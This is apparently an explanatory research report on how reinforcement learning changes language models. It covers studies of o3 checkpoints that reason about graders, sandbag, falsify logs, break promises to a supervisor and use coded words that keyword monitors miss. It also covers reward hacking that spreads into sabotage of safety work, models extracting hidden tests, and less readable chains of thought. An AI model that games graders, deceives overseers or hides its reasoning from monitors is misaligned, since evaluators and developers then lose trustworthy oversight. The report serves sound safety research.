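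If the developer replaces the reference every 400 steps, the KL divergence from the current reference due to this behavior never exceeds 0.24 nats. At β = 0.001, the KL penalty lowers the reward by less than 0.00024 points. The training log wouldn't include the KL from the original model, which reaches 11.7 nats by the end.

The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty leads to the same conclusion, as it did for Deng and colleagues' method. If training reached the best policy before each replacement, 26 rounds at β = 0.001 would have the same effect as one round at about β = 0.00004.

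That formula describes these runs only approximately, partly because of how developers compute the penalty. DeepSeek and Tang and colleagues use an estimate called K3, which gives the right KL on average. But *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) explains that adding K3 directly to the training objective biases the gradient used to update the weights. In its experiments with Qwen2.5-7B at β = 0.1, versions of the penalty with unbiased gradients always did better.

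A plot of KL from the base model over a whole run would show how far the model had moved, at least on the prompts tested, but such plots are scarce for large models. *GRPO-λ* (2025) plots KL from the reference throughout training, but its models are small and had already been trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, so RL had influenced them before the plots begin.

### Other limits have loosened too

Clipping slows a model's movement even without a KL penalty. It commonly stops raising a token's probability once that probability has grown by about 20%. Kojic and colleagues allow 28%. DeepSeek let the probability grow elevenfold in the first RL stage of DeepSeek-R1. It found that a lower limit blocked learning from many tokens and hurt performance, while a higher one could make training unstable. Tang and colleagues cap the weight given to each token but never stop updating its probability.

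On-policy sampling has also become less strict. To avoid leaving GPUs idle, developers now generate responses while updating the model, so some responses come from an older copy. Kojic and colleagues accept responses up to two training steps old, and Khatri and colleagues got their best results by allowing eight. A few steps may make little difference to how close a model stays to its starting point, but Shenfeld and colleagues left that question open, and nobody seems to have tested it directly.

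Developers often correct the particular changes they notice instead of limiting all change. DeepSeek-R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, so DeepSeek gave R1 an extra reward for staying in one language, which slightly reduced its performance. During an early run, JetBrains's assistant began to reason at length in its answers despite being meant to reply briefly, so Kojic and colleagues reduced the reward for responses full of words like "wait" and "hmm". Near the end of training, such words appeared 0.6 times per mathematics response, compared with 7.3 times in a run without this correction.

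This kind of correction works only for changes that someone has noticed and can measure, whereas a KL penalty, at least in principle, also discourages changes that nobody was looking for.

### How much more RL developers now use

DeepSeek used about 100,000 GPU-hours for R1-Zero's RL, which Khatri and colleagues put at 3.75% of its pretraining compute. DeepSeek later disclosed that post-training for DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, used more than 10% as much compute as pretraining. That figure includes post-training stages other than RL.

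Only rough estimates exist for closed models. Khatri and colleagues, citing company announcements, estimate that OpenAI increased RL compute more than tenfold from o1 to o3, and that xAI made a similar increase from Grok 3 to Grok 4. If o1's RL compute was the same share of its pretraining compute as R1-Zero's, a tenfold increase would put o3's share at about 38%. This figure is a guess, because OpenAI hasn't published the share for either model.

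Khatri and colleagues wanted to predict what more RL would achieve. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours comparing training methods, mostly on an 8B model learning mathematics. They fitted the success rate on held-out problems, $R_C$, to a curve that depends on the compute used, $C$:

$$R_C-R_0=\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\mathrm{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $R_0$ is the starting success rate, $A$ is the ceiling the curve approaches, $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. If $B$ were 2, the model would have made 80% of its total gain at twice $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$ and 99% at ten times $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$.

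They fitted the curve to the first half of a 100,000-GPU-hour run, and it closely predicted the second half. Some choices, such as how to normalize advantages, mostly changed how quickly a model approached its ceiling, while others raised the ceiling. Computing the final layer's output at higher precision, which reduces the same numerical mismatch that troubled Tang and colleagues, raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

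A model can keep changing after its success rate on one kind of problem levels off, and ScaleRL has no penalty to discourage this. A flattening curve therefore offers only limited reassurance to proponents of the small-update argument, though it does suggest that RL with a given recipe and dataset eventually stops producing gains. A developer can also get the reward rising again by moving to new data, as Tang and colleagues did after 2,800 steps.

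*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (NVIDIA, 2026) shows how much RL has broadened. The company trained this model with a batch size of 8,192, compared with 512 for R1-Zero, and generated 16 responses to each prompt. The training covered web search, office work, software engineering, safety and chat as well as mathematics and code. This breadth may affect dispositions more than the length of training does. A model that learns only mathematics rarely has a chance to conceal a mistake from a user or misuse a tool, so RL can't directly reinforce such conduct. An agent trained on office work and software projects has many such chances.

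### What longer runs do to the evidence for small updates

As responses get longer during training, the total KL divergence from the starting model rises even if the divergence per token stays the same. More training steps can increase it further. Gao and colleagues estimated how fast KL divergence grows using PPO and short responses, so their estimate may not apply to current runs.

In a longer training run, small updates are more likely to add up to a change that survives rounding, but length alone doesn't guarantee a large change in the weights. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps with a learning rate of 0.000003. If every update moved a weight by that amount in the same direction, the weight would move by about 0.03, more than twice the typical size of a weight in a model like Qwen2.5-1.5B. Yet Mukherjee and colleagues found 86% of R1-Zero's weights unchanged, so most updates must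 have been smaller than the learning rate or canceled each other out.

Tang and colleagues divide their long training run into an early discovery phase, in which the model becomes able to solve more problems, and a longer sharpening phase, in which it solves them more reliably. They describe discovery as unlocking "dormant pathways", which is compatible with the elicitation theory. If they are right, most of a long run makes existing abilities more reliable, which can still change a model's dispositions.

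The number of bits that rewards can supply grows only in proportion to the number of attempts. Ten times as many attempts as R1-Zero had would supply at most 53 million bits, or less than 7 megabytes. That is tiny compared with the information from pretraining, though even R1-Zero's rewards could supply more than enough to change a disposition.

A short run can also change a model's behavior. JetBrains's assistant had only 500 steps of RL, on code, mathematics, tool use, instruction following, reasoning and general knowledge, with no separate safety training. On HarmBench, a test made up of requests for dangerous help, its rate of harmful responses rose from 8.4% to 23.1%. It also complied slightly more often with harmless requests that sound dangerous, which suggests it had become less inclined to refuse in general. This is one model and one test, but the result fits the earlier conjecture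 that training on other tasks can weaken refusals.

### When the starting point already contains RL

A developer can carry the effects of RL into a new model by training it on an RL-trained model's responses. The new model learns much of the same behavior, but its training record does not include how far the RL-trained model moved from its base.

DeepSeek did this when it made R1. It collected about 600,000 correct reasoning responses from a model partway through RL and used them for SFT. These responses total about 4 billion tokens, based on the averages in *DeepSeek-R1*. At 1 bit per token, they could carry more than 700 times as much information as all the rewards in R1-Zero's run.

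Tang and colleagues used the same approach to compress their model's reasoning. They took the shortest correct solution to each problem from the first-stage RL model, had the model remove redundant parts, and fine-tuned the original base model on the shortened solutions. The new model scored 88.1% on AIME 2026, compared with 84.2% for the first-stage model. Further RL raised the new model's score to 92.5%.

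Fine-tuning used a learning rate 35 times that of RL, so a comparison that starts after fine-tuning could miss much of the change.

For Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA trained specialist teachers, some with RL and some with SFT, and then trained one student to match them. It repeated the cycle by starting new teachers from that student and training the student again on their combined guidance. The student wrote its own responses, and training reduced its KL divergence from the relevant teacher at every token. A KL penalty uses the same measure to keep a model close to its base, but here it pulls the model toward its specialist teachers.

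Even a base model may have been trained on text from RL-trained models. Developers often end pretraining with a stage, sometimes called mid-training, on carefully chosen material such as mathematics, code and worked answers. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, this stage took up the last 5 trillion of 20 trillion tokens. In a separate test on a related base model, adding synthetic questions and answers to 100 billion tokens of further pretraining raised its score on GPQA, a science benchmark, from 30.8% to 41.9%. Later RL may have less left to change in such a model.

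NVIDIA's new pretraining data included questions about moral situations, with reasoning written by a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 built for long reasoning. So if the finished model reasons about ethics much as its base model does, that doesn't show that its approach came from human-written text.

This can also happen by accident. DeepSeek says it pretrained R1's base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books, but found that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

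Training on RL outputs can also make a model more human-like, because developers choose which outputs to keep. For R1's first round of SFT, DeepSeek had people rewrite some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a conversational style, then used a language model to rewrite more in the same way. DeepSeek later discarded reasoning that mixed languages or was hard to read. R1 says "I" more often than R1-Zero, and DeepSeek warns that R1's vivid reasoning style mostly reflects these choices.

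This weakens Byrnes's argument that readable chains of thought are evidence that RL has not transformed a model. R1's reasoning is readable partly because DeepSeek restored its readability. Ring-Zero is better evidence for Byrnes, since Tang and colleagues used no human-written reasoning examples after pretraining, yet a judge found their model's reasoning easier to follow than that of four other leading models. However, the judge was itself a language model, and selecting short solutions may have helped.

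## What changed in OpenAI's o3 as outcome-based training went on?

As OpenAI trained o3 on outcome rewards, the model wrote more about how a grader would score its answers. Its behavior also came to depend more on its beliefs about what the grader would reward. The researchers who found this saw no malicious character in its reasoning and very little successful cheating in training. Later safety training reduced these tendencies unevenly but did not eliminate them.

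The most direct public test of the small-update argument on a frontier model compares checkpoints from early and late in one of o3's RL runs, which was aimed at capabilities. OpenAI studied the checkpoints with Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior. The run came before any safety training, so the differences between the checkpoints come from more RL, not from training the model to refuse or to be honest. Most of the behavioral comparisons described so far used much smaller models, or models that had also gone through SFT or distillation in between. However, the early checkpoint had already had some RL, and OpenAI has not published the same tests on o3's base model.

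### Reasoning about the grader

In March 2026, OpenAI published *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, by Bronson Schoen of Apollo and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI. They use "metagaming", a term from tabletop games, to mean a model's reasoning about feedback or oversight that exists outside the scenario in its prompt. For example, a model playing an employee who must file a report is metagaming if it tries to guess which keywords an automatic scorer will look for.

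Metagaming is broader than recognizing a test. A model can metagame without working out whether it is in training, in a test or in real use, and even if it is wrong about what the grader rewards. In one chain of thought, the late checkpoint used "the evaluation" and "the training environment" for what seemed to be the same thing.

The study began with the observation that the finished o3 sometimes remarked that a scenario looked like a test of alignment. Earlier work by the two organizations had shown that such remarks affected how often it misbehaved. To find out where the remarks came from, the researchers gave the same alignment tests to checkpoints from the RL run. The share of responses that mentioned being in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the run included no alignment environments. That share stayed at zero on capability tests, which consisted of hard engineering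 tasks. Metagaming in general rose on both kinds of test, as measured by an automated monitor that flagged it in the chains of thought.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya then looked closely at five environments:

- **Powerseeking Survey Falsification.** The model answers a private survey that will decide which upgrades it gets. It must then give a copy to a safety board, which will deny the upgrades if the answers look too power-seeking.
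- **Sandbagging QA.** The model takes a test and learns that a high score will block its deployment.
- **Log Falsification.** The model has to record values that exceed a limit, under instructions that push it hard toward a goal that honest records would harm.
- **Impossible Coding Task.** The model can't complete the task, but it could claim that it had.
- **Prisoner's Dilemma.** The model plays a repeated game in which deceiving the other player can raise its score.

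In Log Falsification, metagaming increased steadily while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same, so the rise didn't come from longer reasoning giving the model more chances to mention a grader.

As training went on, o3's reasoning about being evaluated came to depend more on its incentives. This reasoning increased significantly over training in the original version of Sandbagging QA, which gave the model a reason to underperform. It did not increase in a second version, where the researchers told the model that a low score would block its deployment. So the increase was not simply a general habit of mentioning tests.

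The model's actions changed too. Over the run, it searched its environment more often for a grader that it assumed was there.

### Words with new meanings

Some of this reasoning used ordinary words in unusual ways. Early in the run, the model rarely wrote "watchers", "scoreboard" or "aggregator". Later it used them more often, increasingly to refer to oversight or scoring outside the scenario. It also used "Redwood", from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, for almost anything to do with safety, deception or evaluation. Across the five environments, it wrote "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI".

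A patient reader can still work out what these words mean, so this is far from the private language of thought that Shah discussed. But it already makes monitoring harder. A monitor that searched only for words such as "reward" or "grader" would have missed these terms, which Schoen and Nitishinskaya found only through extensive manual review. Even with the full text, the researchers often could not tell why the model had acted as it did.

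### What did not get worse

Several of the results are encouraging. In Powerseeking Survey Falsification, the model reasoned about oversight much more by the end of the run, but its rate of misaligned actions, though high throughout, showed no significant net change. An increase in such reasoning therefore did not always come with worse conduct. This result doesn't hold for every environment, and in many of the alignment tests, misaligned actions became more common or stayed about as common as before.

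The researchers also found no sign of emergent misalignment. The model never took on a villainous persona when it misbehaved, and it showed no misaligned behavior or reasoning on a set of questions that had exposed such personas in other models. Successful reward hacking stayed very rare across all the training environments.

If o3 seldom succeeded in cheating, its growing focus on graders is hard to explain by faulty checkers that rewarded cheating. Thinking about what a checker will accept can also help a model earn reward honestly, for example by leading it to handle an unusual input that a hidden test might include. If that explains the tendency, better checkers would not remove it. The process would also differ from the one Byrnes predicts, in which more RL dilutes human decency, because a model can focus more on the grader without becoming more ruthless.

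### What remained after safety training

OpenAI gave o3 safety training before releasing it. A comparison of the late checkpoint with the released model shows no consistent pattern:

| Environment | Metagaming, late checkpoint → released o3 | Misaligned actions, late checkpoint → released o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Log Falsification | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| Impossible Coding Task | 62.1% → 58.3% | Not reported |
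| Sandbagging QA | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

The apparent success on Log Falsification has two possible explanations. The model may have learned to act honestly for good reasons, or it may have learned to stop writing down its thoughts about the grader. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell these apart. Safety training can't easily favor the first over the second, because a model that behaves well by correctly guessing the grading criteria gets the same reward as one that behaves well without thinking about the grader.

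*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a smaller experiment that also bears on what safety training changed. Researchers gave the model an instruction about which number to output, then added a stray field hinting that an odd number would earn reward. The late checkpoint followed the hint against the instruction more often than either the early checkpoint or the released o3. The late checkpoint followed hints even when they were written in Brainfuck, a programming language known to be extremely hard to reason in. It did not follow them when the field was labeled as a cost or a loss, so it wasn't just obeying whatever stood out in the prompt. It sometimes followed the hint even when warned that a person would read its reasoning after any violation, in some cases after deciding that the warning was a bluff.

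In the comments on the post, one reader suggested that safety training had undone or masked a drive toward reward, and that more RL might bring it back. One of the researchers replied that the biggest question was how much of the drive was undone and how much was masked, but that it was "definitely not completely undone". OpenAI has some evidence that the drive can return. When OpenAI gave more capabilities training to models that had already had safety training, reasoning about the reward process increased again, though nobody has studied this in depth.

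Another commenter found the toy results mildly reassuring about scheming, because a model with a secret long-term goal would be foolish to expose its misalignment by taking such obvious bait. The researcher replied that nothing in o3's training up to that point had penalized looking misaligned, and that a model could reasonably expect to get away with it. The researcher thinks nobody can currently tell whether o3 wanted reward for its own sake or as a means to something else, but that the model was probably too weak at long tasks to pursue a hidden goal coherently.

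Metagaming is rare in ordinary use. OpenAI's reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of internal conversations with Codex, its coding agent, and in about 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT's replies. Most everyday requests don't contain the kind of dilemma that the five environments set up, so these figures don't show how the models would reason if one arose.

The pattern has continued in later models, but less clearly. OpenAI reported in its system card for GPT-5.6 that written metagaming rose slightly overall during training, with large differences between datasets. It was slightly more common in the finished GPT-5.6 Sol than in GPT-5.5, but very rare when OpenAI simulated ordinary use. A fall in written metagaming may become harder to interpret. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-6 Astra behaves better than GPT-5.6 Sol on alignment tests, but is also better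 at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

A model can act on a belief about its grader without mentioning it, so what it writes is an unreliable guide to why it acts as it does. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests behavior instead. It calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that the model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. This definition excludes models that score well without any notion of a grader and models that metagame but then ignore the grader.

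When the grader rewards exactly what the developers want, a reward-seeking model and a well-meaning one behave the same. To tell them apart, researchers have to make the model believe that the two parties want different things. Putting this in the prompt doesn't work reliably, because capable models may suspect a trap. In one trial, GPT-5.5 treated a stated conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote the code that the user preferred. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the model's beliefs by training it on invented documents:

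1. They chose a harmless matter of coding style, such as whether to build a list with a one-line "comprehension" or with a loop.
2. A language model wrote thousands of articles, memos and style guides set in a world where OpenAI's automatic grader rewards comprehensions and another authority, such as users, prefers loops. The documents never showed an AI acting on these preferences, since the model might simply have copied it.
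3. They trained one copy of a checkpoint on these documents and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. Each copy learned from about 20 million tokens.
4. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and counted the comprehensions.

In a shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), they call the difference between the copies the grader gap:

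$$\text{Grader gap}=R(G_f,D_{\neg f})-R(G_{\neg f},D_f)$$

Here $R$ is the share of answers with feature $f$, such as comprehensions. In the first copy's documents, the grader $G$ prefers $f$ and the other authority $D$ prefers the opposite, while the second copy's documents reverse these preferences. A model that always follows the grader's preference has a gap of 100 percentage points, one that ignores both preferences has a gap of zero, and one that follows the other authority's preference has a negative gap.

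The test includes the second authority because an earlier version failed without it. In that version, Højmark and colleagues trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents saying that EU law required comprehensions. The model concluded that the leadership must support EU law, and wrote comprehensions.

### How the grader gap grew

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints from o3's capabilities run. They used three coding style choices and four authorities (the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law). For each style choice, they tested every pair of authorities in both directions, so they trained 36 copies of each checkpoint.

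Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap between the grader and each of the three other authorities grew in the grader's favor from the early checkpoint to the late one, with an estimated probability of an increase that rounds to 100%. Gaps between the other authorities changed much less, so later checkpoints had not just become more responsive to anything they read in the documents.

The growth was clear on short Python problems but mixed on a set of longer programming exercises and on coding tasks that included an ethical dilemma. On the dilemma tasks, the estimated probability that the model had moved toward the grader and away from users was only 17%.

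The researchers then repeated the experiment as a test of honesty, because the choice of quotation marks or loops has no moral weight. In the new documents, either the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty, or the reverse. The model then had to complete a programming task that required a restricted editing tool. To get access to the tool, it had to promise a supervisor never to use it.

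| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Believing that the grader rewarded completion about doubled the early checkpoint's odds of breaking a promise and multiplied the late checkpoint's odds by about 68. In one transcript, which the researchers picked as an illustration, the late checkpoint wrote in its reasoning that the leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure, but that the grader would run unit tests. It described its own plan as explicit deception and carried it out. Log Falsification also showed a small gap for the early checkpoint and a large one for the late checkpoint.

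The documents didn't cause the late checkpoint's 87% rate of breaking the promise, because the rate was about as high before it was trained on them. The early checkpoint's rate was also much higher before this training than after either version of it. The experiment therefore doesn't show that RL made o3 less honest by default, but o3's honesty did come to depend more on the grader as RL went on.

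When both checkpoints believed that the grader rewarded honesty, the late one broke its promise 9% of the time and the early one 24%. A safety test could therefore give the more reward-seeking model the better score if the models recognize it as a test of honesty.

### Does the method measure what it should?

Højmark and colleagues tested the method on models whose dispositions they already knew. They fine-tuned three copies of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method correctly identified which authority each copy had been trained to please. The copy trained to please the grader favored the grader over users by 81 points.

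On the other three tests, the copy trained to please users slightly favored the grader. The researchers attribute this to the copy, because the original gpt-oss-120b already favored the grader and the training to please users had worked least well.

A more independent check used two models that Redwood Research had trained by RL to hack coding tests. Averaged over the three other authorities, the grader gap for comprehensions rose from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model. Redwood separately had the impression that gpt-oss-120b had absorbed the hacking more deeply. The documents never mentioned the particular hacks, so the larger gaps suggest that these models had learned something more general than those hacks.

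For o3, the hardest alternative explanation to rule out is that the late checkpoint was better at recalling the documents as it reasoned, and it did mention them more often in its reasoning. When the researchers kept only answers in which the model correctly recalled an authority's preference, the grader gap still grew. But on the ten tests they had added to their original four, this filter left at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers. They also found the same trend among answers of similar length, and all the checkpoints could recall the documents accurately when asked directly.

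All the o3 results come from a single run, and mostly from short programming tasks. They are good evidence that RL can make a model more reward-seeking, but they can't show how often this happens.

### A new disposition, or an old one made stronger?

Most of the evidence suggests that RL strengthened a tendency o3 already had. The early checkpoint occasionally mentioned alignment tests and had a small grader gap on honesty. The two checkpoints hardly differed on another set of tests, which put information about a grader in the prompt. They wrote about the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts and acted to satisfy it in 39% to 42%. The model also didn't become much better during the run at telling tests from real use when researchers asked it to, so the main change was in how readily it used what it knew.

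This is the kind of reweighting that the elicitation theory predicts, since human text is full of students and employees trying to guess what an examiner or a boss wants. But a disposition depends on how reliably a model behaves in a certain way, so o3's changed a great deal. Someone who had tested only the early checkpoint would have greatly underestimated how much the late one's honesty depended on its grader. So even if the small-update argument is right about where the tendency came from, it can be wrong that safety findings carry over.

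A comparison with the base model could show whether the tendency came from human text or from RL before the early checkpoint. The closest public example concerns a simpler trait in a different model. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied OLMo 3 at each stage of training. They looked for a direction in the model's internal activity that separates test questions from real users' messages, and had GPT-5.4 judge how often the model's answers showed awareness of being tested.

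| Stage | Answers with any sign of test awareness, 7B | Answers with any sign of test awareness, 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| After SFT | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| After DPO | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| Reasoning model | 3.2% | 6.1% |

The base models already separated the two kinds of prompt internally, and SFT sharpened the distinction. SFT also accounts for most of the rise in written awareness in the smaller model. In the larger model, the reasoning stage added about as much as SFT did. Nearly all of the answers that showed awareness contained only weak or ambiguous signs of it. A researcher who hadn't tested the base model and the stages in between could have credited the whole increase to reasoning training.

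Heidari and colleagues also found that the internal signal barely predicted which answers would mention a test, so the absence of such a mention in o3's chain of thought may not mean the model was unaware of being tested. But their measure may not suit o3. When Schoen and Nitishinskaya used prompts from the same source to steer o3 toward or away from thinking it was in an evaluation, its behavior changed inconsistently, and they concluded that "evaluation or deployment" was the wrong concept for this model.

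It would be better to compare the grader gap, though a base model is hard to test. It has no stable concept of itself as an assistant with a grader, and it might need some SFT before it could attempt the tasks. Only OpenAI can run this comparison on o3, but Apollo has published its training documents, so other researchers could run it on OLMo 3, whose developers have released the model at every stage.

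## What other behavioral changes have been traced to reinforcement learning?

Controlled comparisons show that RL can spread both misconduct and good conduct well beyond the tasks that rewarded them. Snapshots saved during training show that models became more aware of their graders and that their reasoning became hard to read on a few kinds of task. Most reports of misbehavior by 2026 models provide much less evidence about RL's effects, because they describe finished products.

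### Products, snapshots and matched runs

Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. For example, it more often follows system prompt instructions to assert claims it knows are false. This comparison doesn't show what RL did, because two models from the same company can differ in their pretraining data, their SFT examples and every later stage of training, and any of these could explain the difference.

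Snapshots from one training run are better evidence, because they share all the training before the first snapshot. The o3 studies used this method. It can show that a change happened during RL, but not which part of RL caused it, since the developer may have changed the mix of tasks along the way. Researchers can narrow down the cause with matched runs, which start from the same model, use the same amount of compute, and differ in one thing, such as what the reward favors.

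Reports of misconduct by AI agents in 2026 fall well short of this standard. In the case that most concerned Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 made extensive efforts to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Anthropic describes the failings in such cases as recklessness and a tendency to disregard evidence that the model was on the real internet. Those failings could have come from any stage of training, so the descriptions don't show that RL caused the conduct.

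### Reward hacking that spread

In an experiment published in November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic taught models facts about reward hacks through further pretraining, then trained them by RL in real coding environments where hacking was possible. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models reliably learned to exploit the reward. At about the same point in training, the models also began to misbehave in other ways, including attempts to sabotage AI safety work. Both supporters and critics of the small-update argument can cite this experiment.

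This is much better evidence about RL than a comparison of products, because the two changes appeared together within a training run. It doesn't show how often ordinary training would have the same result, because a model that has read about hacks is more likely to try one. But in o3's capabilities run, successful hacking stayed very rare and the researchers saw no sign of emergent misalignment.

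MacDiarmid and colleagues also reduced the spread while still rewarding the hacking itself. They used a form of inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt presents the unwanted behavior as acceptable. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act rather than to bully. On the persona selection model, a model that cheats unprompted resembles a dishonest character, while one that cheats with permission is just following instructions.

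Some direct evidence for this account comes from GPT-4o. Marks and colleagues cite a study of versions that had become broadly misaligned after narrow fine-tuning. One internal feature had the most control over the misalignment. Strengthening it made the misbehavior more common, and weakening it made the misbehavior less common. The same feature was active when the model read quotations from morally dubious characters in pretraining text. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have made the model rely more on a kind of character it had already learned in pretraining.

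If the same thing happened in MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiment, RL may have changed the models only a little, which is the premise of the small-update argument. But the argument's conclusion would still be wrong, because the models did not keep their earlier dispositions. Safety tests from before RL would not have predicted that rewards for coding could lead to sabotage. Inoculation prompting makes prediction harder still, because two runs can reward much the same hacks and produce models with different dispositions. An evaluator would need to know both the training prompts and what the checker accepted.

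Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, suggest another possible explanation for the spread, which is that training on shortcuts teaches a model to treat the evaluator as separate from the task and as something it can manipulate on other tasks too. Such a model should behave well whenever it thinks good behavior will score well, whereas a model that had taken on a dishonest character should misbehave even when it gains nothing from a grader. The late o3 checkpoint looked more like a model that had learned to manipulate evaluators, since its honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded.

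### Awareness of graders

Anthropic also reports, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, that the model tends to reason about how its work will be graded, with only modest effects on its behavior. According to Højmark and colleagues, a monitor that reads the model's internal activity detected this awareness of grading in about 5% of the RL episodes that Anthropic sampled. Researchers would need the rate at several points in training to tell whether RL increased the awareness.

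Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same weights, compares snapshots of a different version of the model, and Anthropic warns that the final version may have developed differently. The researchers picked 50 random tokens from what the model wrote in each coding episode and used a natural language autoencoder to translate the model's internal activity at each one into a short description. A Claude model then judged whether the descriptions showed awareness of a grader that the model being studied hadn't mentioned.

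These descriptions can be wrong, so the researchers also tested whether the internal activity resembled the activity they saw when they told the model in a prompt that it would be graded. The two methods broadly agreed. A third method, using sparse autoencoders, failed to detect grader awareness.

The model's awareness of graders rose over training, mainly in environments where it could earn more reward by exploiting a grader that was itself a language model. The descriptions usually showed only that the model registered that a grader existed, but some suggested that it was considering how the grader would interpret its actions. This more worrying kind of awareness rose less and appeared almost exclusively in the exploitable environments. The design of the rewards therefore seems to matter a great deal, and more RL with graders that are harder to exploit might not have the same effect.

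To see whether awareness affected behavior, the researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with it. The model then less often presented minor choices as judgment calls, advertised its own good conduct, or declared that it was following the user's instructions. Its reward also fell, but its approach to the coding problems mostly stayed the same, and misaligned behavior did not increase dramatically. The researchers did not test whether amplifying the awareness would increase cheating.

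The model showed little awareness of a grader in transcripts of real coding work at Anthropic, so a habit that depends on that awareness may weaken after training. Losing some self-praise would be harmless, but it would be a serious problem for a developer if a model's honesty depended on a grader in the same way. When Anthropic rewrote some training prompts to look more like real use, the rewarded habits became less common but awareness of the grader fell only modestly, so other features of the training prompts must also have encouraged those habits.

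METR, an organization that tests what AI models can do on their own, detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent setup (METR, 2026). In one software task, the model included exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

The cheating made the model's abilities hard to measure. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a task would take a human if the model has a 50% chance of completing it. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. METR also saw the model reason about its evaluation environment.

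GPT-5.6 Sol is a finished product, so these results can't show how much of the cheating came from RL. METR adds that prompts and task instructions can change the rate of cheating. METR was somewhat reassured by how openly the model misbehaved, because this suggests that OpenAI would also detect more dangerous tendencies. If later models misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, since those models could have learned to avoid detection.

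### Reasoning that became harder to read

Anthropic saw Mythos 5's chains of thought become less readable in a few RL environments. In long attempts, the model began to use invented jargon, odd punctuation and emojis. Anthropic's researchers had used Claude models to summarize several hundred thousand transcripts from across training, then read many of the summaries and related transcripts.

The worst case was a card puzzle near the end of training. In most attempts with long reasoning, the model started in ordinary language and gradually shifted to strings of card symbols, arrows, hyphens and skulls, with an occasional German curse.

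Mythos 5's text in the card puzzle shows some of the drift toward random tokens that Byrnes would expect if RL had transformed a model, but the model typically returned to more normal language shortly before it used a tool or answered a person. The review also found no clear sign of unexpected coherent goals. Much of the strange text was still about where to move the cards, so the model's wording had changed far more than its apparent aim.

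The finished Mythos 5's reasoning is somewhat denser and contains more jargon than that of earlier Claude models, and on rare occasions it is almost completely illegible. RL may not be the only cause, because this comparison is between finished models that may also differ in other ways. SHADE-Arena tests whether a model can carry out a hidden task while a monitor watches. Despite its denser reasoning, Mythos 5 was generally worse on this test than the earlier Mythos Preview at hiding its intentions from a monitor that read its reasoning.

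Comparing readability across companies is harder because researchers don't agree on what to measure. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that some studies ask people whether they can interpret a chain of thought, while others ask an AI judge whether a person could follow it. A chain of thought can also read smoothly but skip a crucial step that only a strong model could fill in, so a strong AI judge might approve reasoning that a weaker, cheaper monitor could not check. This is another reason to be cautious about the AI judge's favorable verdict on Ring-Zero's reasoning.

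The persona selection model leaves open whether a model's reasoning will stay readable. Marks and colleagues would expect it to stay readable if the model treats its chain of thought as the Assistant's own thinking. But the model could also treat it as background computation that helps produce the Assistant's answer, in which case nothing about the Assistant's character would keep it readable.

### Rewarding good conduct

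Rewarding good conduct might improve a model's behavior in general, just as rewarding hacking can worsen it. Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI tested this with matched runs. They wrote fifteen descriptions of beneficial traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, and had a language model create difficult conversations that called for them. In one, a user has lost the data for a lab report due in 45 minutes and wants something honest to hand in. Each conversation came with criteria for a good answer.

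The baseline model had only OpenAI's standard RL data. In the other runs, Jagadeesh and colleagues replaced 5% of that data and kept the amount of compute the same:

| Conversations in the 5% | What the reward favored | Result compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| All twelve subject areas | Beneficial traits | Better on 44 of 53 separate tests, by 9.1 points on average |
| Health only | Beneficial traits | Better on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, by 11.3 points on average |
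| All except health and science | Beneficial traits | Similar gains on health and mental-health tests |
| All twelve subject areas | General helpfulness and following instructions | No significant gain on any of 10 representative tests |

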